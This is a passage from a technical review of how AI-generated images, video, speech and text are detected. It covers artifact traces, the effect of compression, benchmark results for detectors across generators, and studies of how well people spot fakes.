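Rounding works in a similar way. Rounding a whole-dollar price changes nothing, but rounding $3.37 changes it by 37 cents. An image from a diffusion model is already close to something the model can produce, so it changes little when the model reconstructs it. A real photograph changes more because it contains details the model can't quite reproduce.

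Several later detectors build on the idea. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes SeDID, which uses the errors that accumulate as an image is converted to noise and back, and FakeInversion, which uses Stable Diffusion to detect images from other generators. FakeInversion's approach matters because examiners can rarely access a commercial model's inner workings. The basic test should weaken as generators improve, since a model that could produce any real photograph would rebuild real and generated images equally well. In the experiment by Cozzolino and colleagues, the model already rebuilt real photographs nearly unchanged when it added only a moderate amount of noise.

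### The counterparts in synthetic speech

A typical speech synthesizer first predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A second network, the vocoder, turns the chart into a sound wave. It expands roughly a hundred columns per second of audio into tens of thousands of samples. Many vocoders do this with the same kind of upsampling layers as image generators, and these layers can leave faint tones at regular frequencies for the same reason. The chart also usually omits phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so the vocoder has to reconstruct it and may do so imperfectly.

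Synthetic speech used to have flat intonation, missing breaths and abrupt joins between sounds, which were the audible equivalents of flicker. Better systems have removed much of this. The vocoder's traces are mostly inaudible, so listeners don't complain about them. These traces might not have reached the accountant who took a call from a fake executive, because a traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz and removes any trace outside that range.

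### How compression and reposting erase traces

Resizing and compression can remove the ripple from the upsampling example, however good the generator was. Halving the image's size by averaging each pair of pixels turns 100, 98, 100, 98 into 99, 99. JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a sum of waves and rounds the finest waves most coarsely, so a weak ripple often rounds to zero.

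Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, measured the loss. They took 100 real and 1,000 generated images and simulated five rounds of reposting, randomly cropping, resizing and compressing each copy. They made four copies of each image in the first round, then two from each of the previous round's copies in every later round, for a total of 124 copies per image. Detectors' scores for real and fake images overlapped more with each round. The researchers also collected 9,646 copies of 162 real and fake images that had gone viral. The table gives the average accuracy of six detectors, weighting real and fake images equally.

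| What the examiner checks | Simulated reposts | Viral images |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| The largest copy | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| All copies, simple average | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| All copies, weighted by quality | 81.6% | 70.3% |

Choosing the largest copy is unreliable because someone may have enlarged a badly compressed version. Averaging every copy didn't help with viral images because the degraded copies outweighed the good ones.

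The weighting method first estimates the visual quality of each copy. For every quality level, Guillaro and colleagues fitted two bell curves to images of known origin, one for the scores of real images and one for the scores of fakes. The evidence from a copy is the logarithm of the fake curve's height divided by the real curve's height at that copy's score. Suppose clean fakes score 3 on average and clean real images −3, both with a spread of 2. A clean copy that scores 2 then contributes 3 units of evidence that the image is fake. If degraded copies average only 0.5 and −0.5 with the same spread, a score of 2 contributes 0.5 units. The method adds up the evidence from the copies as if they were independent, which the researchers acknowledge they are not.

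Even with this method, average accuracy on viral images was only 70.3%, though detectors varied widely. B-Free was right on 78.4% of single viral copies and 86.1% with weighting. According to Cozzolino and colleagues, its training pairs each real image with a regenerated version that differs even at the lowest frequencies. They also found that their own detector was fairly stable under resizing and heavy JPEG compression. Coarse traces therefore seem more useful than fine ones for checking images from social media.

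### Word probability in machine-written text

Text detectors analyze word choice. They can score a text with any language model, called the reader model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The surprise of the actual token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 5% scores 3.0. Early detectors relied on generated text's tendency to have lower average surprise than human text.

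Training a model to be an assistant can further lower the average surprise per token of its text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories at each stage of training. A base model from the other family, trained only to continue text, then measured how surprising the stories were. After assistant training, OLMo-2's stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25% less surprising. For Zephyr, this is like going from about eight equally likely choices for each token to about five. Nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers.

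Some people also write predictably. In a 2023 test that Schnell describes, 89 of 91 essays by non-native English writers were flagged as AI-generated by at least one detector.

Predictable wording may also be a poor sign that a newer model wrote a text. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that all nine recent models they tested used rare word combinations more often than human writers did. The models also wrote more sentences in which a lifeless thing performs a human or animal action, such as an asymmetry that "bites". Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short answers whether or not people find them easy to read. When they penalized a model for length in a small experiment, its phrasing became less human-like. The models' text still has a recognizable style, but a detector built to flag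 bland, predictable wording could miss it.

### Why assistants have a recognizable style

Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences between answers. The answers people prefer to receive differ from the ones people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show what follows. If a model starts out matching human answers exactly, standard preference training aims for a new distribution in which

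new share of an answer ∝ human share × e^(reward ÷ β),

where the reward measures how much people like the answer and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Suppose 50% of people would answer a question bluntly, 30% fairly fully and 20% very thoroughly, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a β of 1. After training, the shares are 18%, 29% and 53%. A person could have written any of these answers, but very thorough ones are now more than twice as common. The total variation distance from human answers has risen from 0 to 0.33. The average reward, which is the only standard of quality the training used, has also risen.

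The distance stays at 0 only if people like all the answers equally. Yuan and colleagues experimented with two open models, using only human-written answers and human votes. The more unevenly they weighted the answers, the less probability the models gave to human answers they had not seen. The same happened when the researchers favored the unpopular answers or assigned the weights at random.

Studies that compare base models with assistants find that the assistants write less like people. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models the first part of thousands of human texts and asked them to continue in the same style. The assistants used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and the word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Llama 3's base versions were much closer to human usage.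 Larger, more capable models were no closer than smaller ones.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, ran commercial detectors on text from post-trained assistants and base models, matching the opening text and the length. The detectors flagged the assistants' more polished text far more often. Pangram flagged 98.5% of it, compared with 9.2% of the base models' text, and GPTZero flagged 84.5%, compared with 2.9%.

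Assistant training may not be the only cause. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that 13 models of very different sizes consistently overused stock phrases and lists, and it calls this pattern universal among models that write one token at a time. "In conclusion" was roughly fifty times as common as in the models' reference texts. Size made little difference there either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found less variety of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, in newer assistants' news articles than in those of older base models, so newer models are not obviously getting closer to human variety.

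The styles are specific enough to identify a developer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 which company's model had written a text. It was right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models but only 35% of those from eight other labs. It attributed nearly all the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that some labs train on competitors' outputs, which would also pass on the style.

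### How accurate detectors and readers are

The best detectors of machine-written text are very accurate. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the finding that general-purpose models match its product does not favor the company.

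Memorization of old test material can't explain much of this, because accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training than on the older fiction. General models have also improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy closely tracked general capability across 61 models, so for text, the same progress that improves generation is also improving detection.

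Progress has not helped every detector equally. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested detectors and experienced readers on articles from three 2024 models, the newest of which was OpenAI's o1-pro. The table shows the share of each model's 30 articles that they caught.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, strict setting | 97% | 80% | 10% |
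| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rely on word probability, and both did worse on o1-pro. Pangram, which learns from examples, did not.

The five readers often used AI for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles. People who rarely or never used AI for writing were confident but did little better than guessing, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. But one of the five experienced readers caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The models in the study are now two years old, and AI writing style has changed since.

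Admissions officers did less well on more recent material. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five of them to rate essays from applicants to a master's program, and their AUROC was 0.70. GPTZero's labels served as the correct answers, so this score partly measures agreement with a detector. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have had much influence. The researchers also found no higher false alarm rate for international applicants, so the unfairness seen in 2023 is not inevitable.

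It hasn't gone away everywhere, however. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages and had an AUROC of 0.29, meaning that it usually rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than actual machine text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The scores of seven detectors changed meaningfully, even though the author and content stayed the same.

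Mixed authorship causes the most disagreement. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI lightly edited human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero 38 to 49%. A university that bans all AI assistance might count these flags as correct, while one that wants to know who did the thinking would count them as false alarms. Desai and colleagues found that the leading general models were right about the prose in only 77 to 81% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the wording.

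### Flaws and by-products

Training tends to remove traces that it penalizes or that users complain about. Some of these traces are therefore flaws that should eventually disappear, while others are by-products that can survive large improvements in quality.

| Trace | Kind | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blending seam | Flaw | Absent when a system generates the whole frame |
| Flicker, flat intonation | Flaw | Much reduced |
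| Missing pulse | Flaw | Good face swaps copy a pulse from the source video |
| Upsampling peaks | Visible part a flaw, the rest a by-product | Weaker, sometimes still detectable |
| Autoencoder shift | By-product | Lasts as long as generators use an autoencoder |
| Coarse spectral mismatch | By-product, cause unknown | Detectable in a generator from late 2025 |
| Assistant style | By-product of preference training | Still strong, but its details change |

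Developers can weaken or remove by-products by adding a spectral penalty to reduce the peaks or by adopting a design without an autoencoder. They have had little reason to do either for the sake of realism, because viewers can't see the difference. Reposting is often the more immediate threat to an image's fine traces, since it can erase them whatever developers do.

Style is the one trace here that users' preferences help produce, since it comes from training models to give answers people like. It can still change when readers object to it. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer hard-to-read constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. Style also depends on what developers train for. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the detector Pangram caught 97% of text from ordinary prompted models but only 3% of text from models further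 trained on particular authors' books.

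## Tests of detectors on better and worse generators

A trace that survives in a new generator's output helps an overseer only if the overseer's detector responds to it. Benchmarks test this by running the same detectors on fakes from many generators. Detectors usually do worse on newer generators. This may be because the newer fakes are closer to real material, or because they are unfamiliar to detectors trained on older fakes, so the drop alone doesn't show that better fakes are harder to catch. Retraining can fix a failure caused by unfamiliarity, but if the fakes have moved closer to real material, any detector has less to find.

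### Quality and difficulty across video generators

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, ran 33 detectors on AIGVDBench, a collection of more than 440,000 videos. About 20,000 are real and the rest come from 31 generators released between 2023 and early 2025. The 20 open-source generators worked from descriptions of the real videos, so their videos have similar content.

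In the main test, 22 of the detectors were trained on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and then tested on videos from the others. Most had an AUROC of 100% or just under on Open-Sora itself. The detectors' averages over all 20 open-source generators ranged from 66% to 92%. The table shows results for two of these detectors on some of the text-to-video generators. The quality score combines the look of single frames, the steadiness of the subject and background, and the smoothness and amount of motion.

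| Generator | Quality score | UnivFD | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora (used in training) | 73.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LTX | 77.4 | 94.7 | 83.1 |
| AccVideo | 77.9 | 60.1 | 82.8 |
| VideoCrafter | 78.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| EasyAnimate | 79.6 | 88.7 | 97.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | 80.9 | 61.4 | 78.6 |

Wan 2.1 has the best quality score, and its videos are hard to catch. EasyAnimate ranks second, but its videos are fairly easy to catch. AccVideo is only average in quality, yet UnivFD does even worse on its videos than on Wan's. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 11 text-to-video generators missing from the training data, the rank correlation between quality and AUROC is 0.05 for UnivFD and 0.28 for Effort, so Effort did, if anything, slightly better on the better generators.

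To see how far the results depended on Open-Sora, Ma and colleagues trained three detectors of different designs separately on each of 12 text-to-video generators. They tested every trained version on all 12, which gives a 12 × 12 grid of scores for each detector. Each row shows how well training on one generator carries over to the rest, and each column shows how easy one generator's videos are to catch.

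Detectors tended to do worse against higher-quality generators, but quality did not reliably predict individual results. Training on RepVideo worked best for the detector I3D but not for the other two, UnivFD and DeCoF. VideoCrafter was the easiest generator for UnivFD and DeCoF to detect, but not for I3D. Training on Wan 2.1, the highest-quality generator, did not produce the best detector.

The relationship between video quality and detection sometimes reversed depending on the detector's training data. Detectors trained on Open-Sora did worse as frames became sharper and cleaner, while those trained on high-quality generators often did better as some quality measures rose. A likely reason is that Open-Sora has the lowest quality score of the 12 generators, so better videos also differ more from the data its detectors were trained on. For a detector trained on Wan 2.1, worse videos differ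 more from the training data. Ma and colleagues conclude that similarity to the training data matters more than quality, though they infer that similarity mostly from the detectors' results.

Fakes are also harder to catch when the generator is given more real input. The detector CNNSpot had an AUROC of 96.8 on LTX videos made from text, 81.4 on those made from a still image and 71.8 on those made from another video. Most detectors' scores followed the same order.

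### Changing the settings of one generator

Two generators differ in many ways besides quality, so Ma and colleagues also varied the settings of a single one, EasyAnimate. The guidance scale controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. The number of sampling steps is how many rounds of noise removal it performs, and EasyAnimate's developers recommend 50. The researchers generated 200 fakes at each setting and tested them alongside 200 real videos. The table shows DeCoF's AUROC after training on two generators.

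| EasyAnimate setting | Quality score | Trained on AnimateDiff | Trained on IPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance 1 | 76.3 | 85.5 | 35.2 |
| Guidance 4 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 72.2 |
| Guidance 12 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 94.5 |
| 30 steps | 69.0 | 56.4 | 96.0 |
| 50 steps | 79.0 | 83.9 | 82.3 |
| 70 steps | 75.1 | 72.7 | 90.4 |

As guidance increased, video quality rose and then fell, but the fakes kept getting easier to catch for detectors trained on nearly every dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest that strong guidance makes videos more alike and so easier to recognize. For detectors trained on AnimateDiff videos, the fakes got harder to catch, and nobody has explained why. The AnimateDiff and AccVideo training videos both used a guidance scale of 1, yet the fakes got easier to catch for detectors trained on AccVideo, so that setting alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

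The sampling-step results fit a simple rule even less well. Tested on the same fakes, the version of DeCoF trained on AnimateDiff did best on the highest-quality videos, while the version trained on IPOC did worst on them. Ma and colleagues attribute the split to the quality of the training videos, but IPOC has a better overall quality score than AnimateDiff (79.0 against 77.6), so the explanation must be something narrower than overall quality. Small samples can't account for these swings, because for detectors trained on Open-Sora, scores at the default settings differed by only one to four points from those on the full test set.

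### New generators and old training data

The generators in AIGVDBench are well behind current ones. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Its benchmark has 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and 2,420 generated clips. A vision-language model described each real clip, and the generators worked from those descriptions. The three open-source generators also made versions that start from the real clip's first frame. The test excludes sound.

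The researchers tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table compares the AUROC of four of them on the new clips and on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 benchmark of face swaps and animated faces.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 |

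GenD-PE was the best of the nine detectors on the new clips, while DFD-FCG, which had been best on the old ones, did no better than guessing. The new fakes are more realistic, but they are also generated whole, so they lack the seams of a face swap. Effort's performance suggests that this difference matters a lot, since it averaged 94.1 on 11 closed-source generators when Ma and colleagues trained it on Open-Sora videos.

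Individual scores also varied a lot around these averages. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 and 56.7 on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Effort scored only 13.6 on clips from Grok Imagine, because it usually rated them less suspicious than real clips.

A score that low is evidence that the Grok clips are easy to separate from the real ones, because it means Effort mostly ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 86.4. By the formula for the ceiling on AUROC, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of clips must then be at least about 0.48, subject to sampling error. An operator can't exploit this without knowing in advance which generators reverse the scores, but a detector's failure is still poor evidence of high statistical fidelity.

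### Retraining on one new generator

Retraining a detector shows whether it misses fakes because they are unfamiliar or because they are high quality, since the fakes in the test stay the same. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official statements, such as press briefings, from one generator at a time, which gave it only 71 fake clips. The training clips all started from a real first frame. The researchers then tested the detector on the other two kinds of clip, direct-to-camera videos and studio interviews.

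| Tested on | Original training | HunyuanVideo | Wan 2.2 | LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5 | 96.8 | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6 | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 50.6 | 65.5 |
| LTX 2.3, from an image | 86.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 78.5 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 76.0 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 72.3 |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's AUROC on Grok clips from 66.5 to 96.8, although the training data included no Grok clips. Most of the earlier failure on Grok therefore came from the training data. Part of the gain may have come from training on this benchmark's real clips and file formats, not just on generated video.

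Retraining did not reliably help with the other two generators. Training on Wan 2.2 left the mean almost unchanged and reduced detection of Kling to the level of guessing. Training on LTX lowered the mean and even made the detector worse at catching LTX clips that start from an image, the type it had just trained on. Some of this may be chance, because there were so few training clips. Still, an operator who retrains on whatever new generator is available could end up with a worse detector, and would need to test it on new fakes from several other generators to find out.

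### What viewers missed and detectors caught

Shykula and colleagues also showed clips to people, mostly students at technical universities. An estimated 118 participants completed 232 sessions, each with 30 silent five-second clips. Half the clips were fake, and equal numbers of clips came from DF26, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, a collection of deepfakes with talking faces.

| Clips | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
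|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 points |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50.0 points |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 42.6 points |

People were clearly worse at catching the new fakes, and since their false alarm rate barely changed, they had not simply become more trusting. But they still called 52.6% of fakes fake, compared with 24% of real clips. Someone who could not tell the clips apart would call both fake equally often. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is therefore too strong, because it relies on the mistaken reading of a 52.6% catch rate as near chance.

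The subtitle is about right for one set of fakes. When LTX 2.3 started from a real frame, viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real clips fake. This figure comes from 107 answers, so the true rate could be as high as a third, but these viewers evidently saw little or nothing wrong. Yet three detectors trained on old face manipulations had AUROCs of 79.5, 81.5 and 83.8 on the same generator's clips. The highest implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between the real and fake clips.

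Like the StyleGAN faces, the LTX clips therefore had very high perceptual fidelity and much lower statistical fidelity. When a clip begins with a real photograph of a person, the generator has fewer chances to make visible errors.

Some of the differences the detectors picked up may not come from the generator. Shykula and colleagues left each generator's output as it was encoded, so the LTX clips averaged 0.91 megabits per second and the real clips 3.26. A detector might be reacting to the heavier compression, and re-encoding the files at the same bitrate could remove that clue. Compression can't fully explain the scores, since PwTF-DVD scored only 41.9 on HunyuanVideo's image-to-video clips, which had an even lower bitrate. But until someone repeats the test with matched files, the LTX result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

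Grok Imagine shows the opposite pattern. Viewers caught 76.5% of its clips, a higher share than for any other generator, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on them. People and detectors were using different evidence, and a human reviewer could have improved considerably on the detectors' verdicts for Grok.

### Preference ratings and catch rates

If people prefer more realistic clips, they should miss more fakes from the generators they like best. DF26 allows a small test of this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, rates video generators using Elo, the system used in chess, based on votes between pairs of clips. The table compares those ratings with the catch rates of DF26's viewers for text-to-video clips.

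| Generator | Preference rating | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% |

To get the rank correlation, number the generators from 1 to 7 on each measure and take the difference between the two ranks. Veo, for example, is sixth from the bottom on preference and third from the bottom on catch rate, a difference of 3. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is

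1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (7 × 48) = 0.68.

People detected output from the higher-rated generators somewhat more often, the opposite of what one would expect if higher preference ratings meant greater realism. But the comparison has only seven data points. Random orderings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 11% of the time, and swapping Veo and Kling, whose ratings differ by one point, would change the correlation to 0.75.

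The comparison is also uneven because the four highest-rated generators are commercial, and platform restrictions kept the researchers from making fake official statements with them. If viewers find fake official statements harder to judge than fake interviews, they would catch a smaller share of the fakes from the three open-source generators for that reason alone.

Preference ratings also don't measure realism. Voters may favor attractive lighting, dramatic motion or close attention to the prompt, and they judge many kinds of scenes, not only people talking. A polished clip can win votes and still look artificial. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that training text models on preferred answers moved them away from what people actually write. The correlation is too fragile to show that better generators are easier for people to catch, but it is a reason not to use leaderboard rank as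 a measure of how deceptive a generator is.

### Images sorted by quality

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) sorts 42 still-image generators into groups of increasing quality. Its 1.43 million images include real photographs and images generated from descriptions of such photographs. Three automated preference models measured quality by comparing images that different open-source generators made from the same prompt. The table gives each group's average share of wins in these comparisons and the average AUROC of detectors that had not been trained on the paper's images.

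| Group | Generators released | Share of wins | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2022–2025 | 42.7% | 87.1 |
| Validation | 2023–2025 | 55.5% | 85.4 |
| Test | 2023–2025 | 59.3% | 83.6 |
| Expert | 2024–2026 | 67.8% (open-source only) | 71.6 |

Detection falls steadily as quality rises, but the better groups also contain newer generators, so the table can't separate the effects of quality and age. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Gushchin and colleagues list individual results for 11 off-the-shelf detectors, which average only about 58 on the validation images and 53 on the open-source Expert images, so the averages in the table must come from a different selection of detectors.

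The researchers built the Expert group in three steps, and the average AUROC fell most when they kept only the strongest generators. They started with images whose subject matter and general appearance were about equally common among real and generated pictures, which lowered the average from 82.6 to 80.9. Keeping only the strongest generators lowered it to 72.3. They then required every generated image to get at least 8 out of 10 from a vision-language model on each of several measures of quality, but choosing better-looking images from the same generators lowered the average only to 71.6.

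Even among the strongest generators, the most preferred were not the hardest to detect. HiDream-I1-Full won the most comparisons of any open-source generator, and detectors averaged 83 on it. Kandinsky 5 ranked fourth of the seven open-source generators in the Expert group but was the hardest to detect, with an average of 61. SD 3.5 Large-Turbo had the lowest quality of the seven and was the easiest to detect, which fits the expected pattern.

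Gushchin and colleagues then retrained detectors on images from 19 generators in the training group. The table shows test results on the open-source Expert images and the easier test group for four detectors that retraining helped.

| Detector | Expert, before | Expert, after | Test group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 44.0 | 82.3 | 92.8 |
| RINE | 54.7 | 85.1 | 96.3 |
| DRCT | 65.6 | 82.6 | 94.9 |
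| Effort | 55.3 | 66.7 | 79.1 |

None of the Expert generators were in the training data, and most of the training generators were older and worse. Retraining still raised these detectors' scores on Expert images by 11 to 38 points. This gain is a rough measure of how much unfamiliarity had lowered their scores, although retraining also trained them on the collection's real photographs. After retraining, a gap of 10 to 13 points remained between the Expert group and the test group.

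This remaining gap is the best evidence here that newer, better generators are harder to catch for reasons beyond a dated training set. Simple absence from the training data doesn't explain it, since in the test group, retrained detectors averaged 86.5 on generators they had trained on and 85.3 on the others, and in the validation group they did slightly better on the unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity could still explain the gap if the newest generators leave traces unlike those of any older model. Training detectors on some Expert generators and testing them on the rest would help settle this.

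Retraining also made some detectors worse on older images. Effort's AUROC on WildFake, an older collection of images found online, fell from 89.9 to 48.6 after retraining, and UnivFD's fell from 80.8 to 55.0. People can keep using old generators for years, so an operator who retrains only on recent fakes may stop catching those from older generators.

### Multimodal models as detectors

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can judge whether a picture is real without special training, so they might lose less accuracy on images from new generators. On the Expert images, 18 open models had a median AUROC of 62.5. The best, Qwen3-VL 235B, reached 73.4, which is higher than most of the off-the-shelf detectors scored but well below the best retrained ones. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. Letting a model reason before answering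 made it perform worse in both cases that Gushchin and colleagues tested.

The models' answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek-VL2 caught 58% of a set of fake videos and recognized 95.5% of the real ones. This apparent skill disappeared when they changed the question. The model called almost every video real when asked for a verdict with a short explanation, and almost every video fake when given a list of possible flaws to choose from.

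Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested six commercial models on 350 generated faces and 50 real ones. In one experiment the models judged a single image, and in another they had to pick the fake from a pair. The table gives the six models' average accuracy for each source of fakes.

| Generator | Single image | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 85.7% |
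| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 64.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 43.6% |

Newer versions from Google and OpenAI were much harder to catch than their predecessors, but Seedream 4.5 was slightly easier to catch than 4.0. None of the six models was trained specifically to detect one generator's output, so a narrow training set explains less of these differences than of those in the earlier tests. Training data may still explain part of them, since older AI images have had more time to enter the models' general training data.

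In the single-image tests, a model's accuracy may partly reflect a habit of answering "real" or "fake". The pairs avoid that problem because exactly one image in each is fake. On pairs with a Gemini 3 face, Gemini 2.5 identified the fake only 21.3% of the time, usually picking the real photograph instead. GPT-5.2 identified it 80% of the time. The Gemini 3 faces were evidently distinguishable from the real ones, but only GPT-5.2, the strongest judge, usually identified which was fake.

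Detection also improved with newer judges. GPT-4o averaged 58.3% on single images, GPT-5 64.5% and GPT-5.2 78.8%. Desai and colleagues similarly found that general models get better at recognizing AI text as they become more capable. The image evidence is much more limited, with 50 faces per generator. All the real faces came from a well-known public collection that the models may have seen in training, which could have made the test easier.

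### Misses that cause no alarm

Genuine images stay the same when people switch to a new generator, so a detector with a fixed threshold keeps its old false alarm rate while its catch rate falls. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (August 2026) found this pattern in five networks trained on art from older diffusion models. The study tested them on 10,000 images in ten styles from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is a better generator and also has a different architecture. The networks passed many of the new images as human work and still wrongly flagged little human art.

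The retrained detectors in REALIS behaved the same way. At the default threshold, their average catch rate fell from 69.3% on the test group to 44.7% on the Expert group, while their false alarm rate stayed at about 16%. An operator who learns of mistakes mainly through complaints from people whose real work was flagged would therefore not notice the drop. Someone trying to evade the detector would need only access to a newer generator, not technical skill.

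Operators can fix some of these misses without retraining the detector. On one Expert generator, a retrained detector called DMID had an AUROC of about 92 but caught only 35% of the fakes, because its threshold was too high for that generator. DMID flagged fewer than 1% of real images, so an operator has room to lower the threshold. To choose the new threshold, the operator needs a sample of recent fakes and has to collect it before knowing that anything is wrong.

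## Experiments with human viewers and listeners

Automated detectors often fail on a new generator because they weren't trained on its output. People learn from experience too, but their sight and hearing stay much the same from one fake to the next, so the share of fakes they catch measures perceptual fidelity more directly. However, many studies report only overall accuracy, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of real items wrongly flagged.

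### The baseline from older studies

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
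| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the pooled results are compatible with guessing, but also with modest skill and, for audio, considerable skill. In the same meta-analysis, Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 results as odds ratios and got 0.64, which they convert to 39% accuracy. The two summaries differ by about 17 points, which is a good reason not to quote either as the human detection rate.

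Most of the fakes in this research are also very old by now. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of fakes that imitate existing people, which it found through a search that ended in December 2023. Almost all the videos and images were face swaps or lip-syncs, many of them from collections such as FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and the DeepFake Detection Challenge. GANs generated some of them. Quality varied a lot even within a single collection.

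A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 people, using only still images of faces. Accuracy was 56.1%, this time above chance, and people identified real faces more accurately than fake ones. Results again varied widely between studies.

### Faces and video clips

People do much better on some kinds of picture. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study in which 50,444 people caught 76% of synthetic photographs and wrongly flagged 26% of authentic ones. The fakes came from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and included full-figure shots and group scenes as well as portraits. A generator has to get many more hands and faces right in a group scene, which may explain the better result. The researchers collected no demographic data, so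 the participants may also have been unusually good at spotting fakes.

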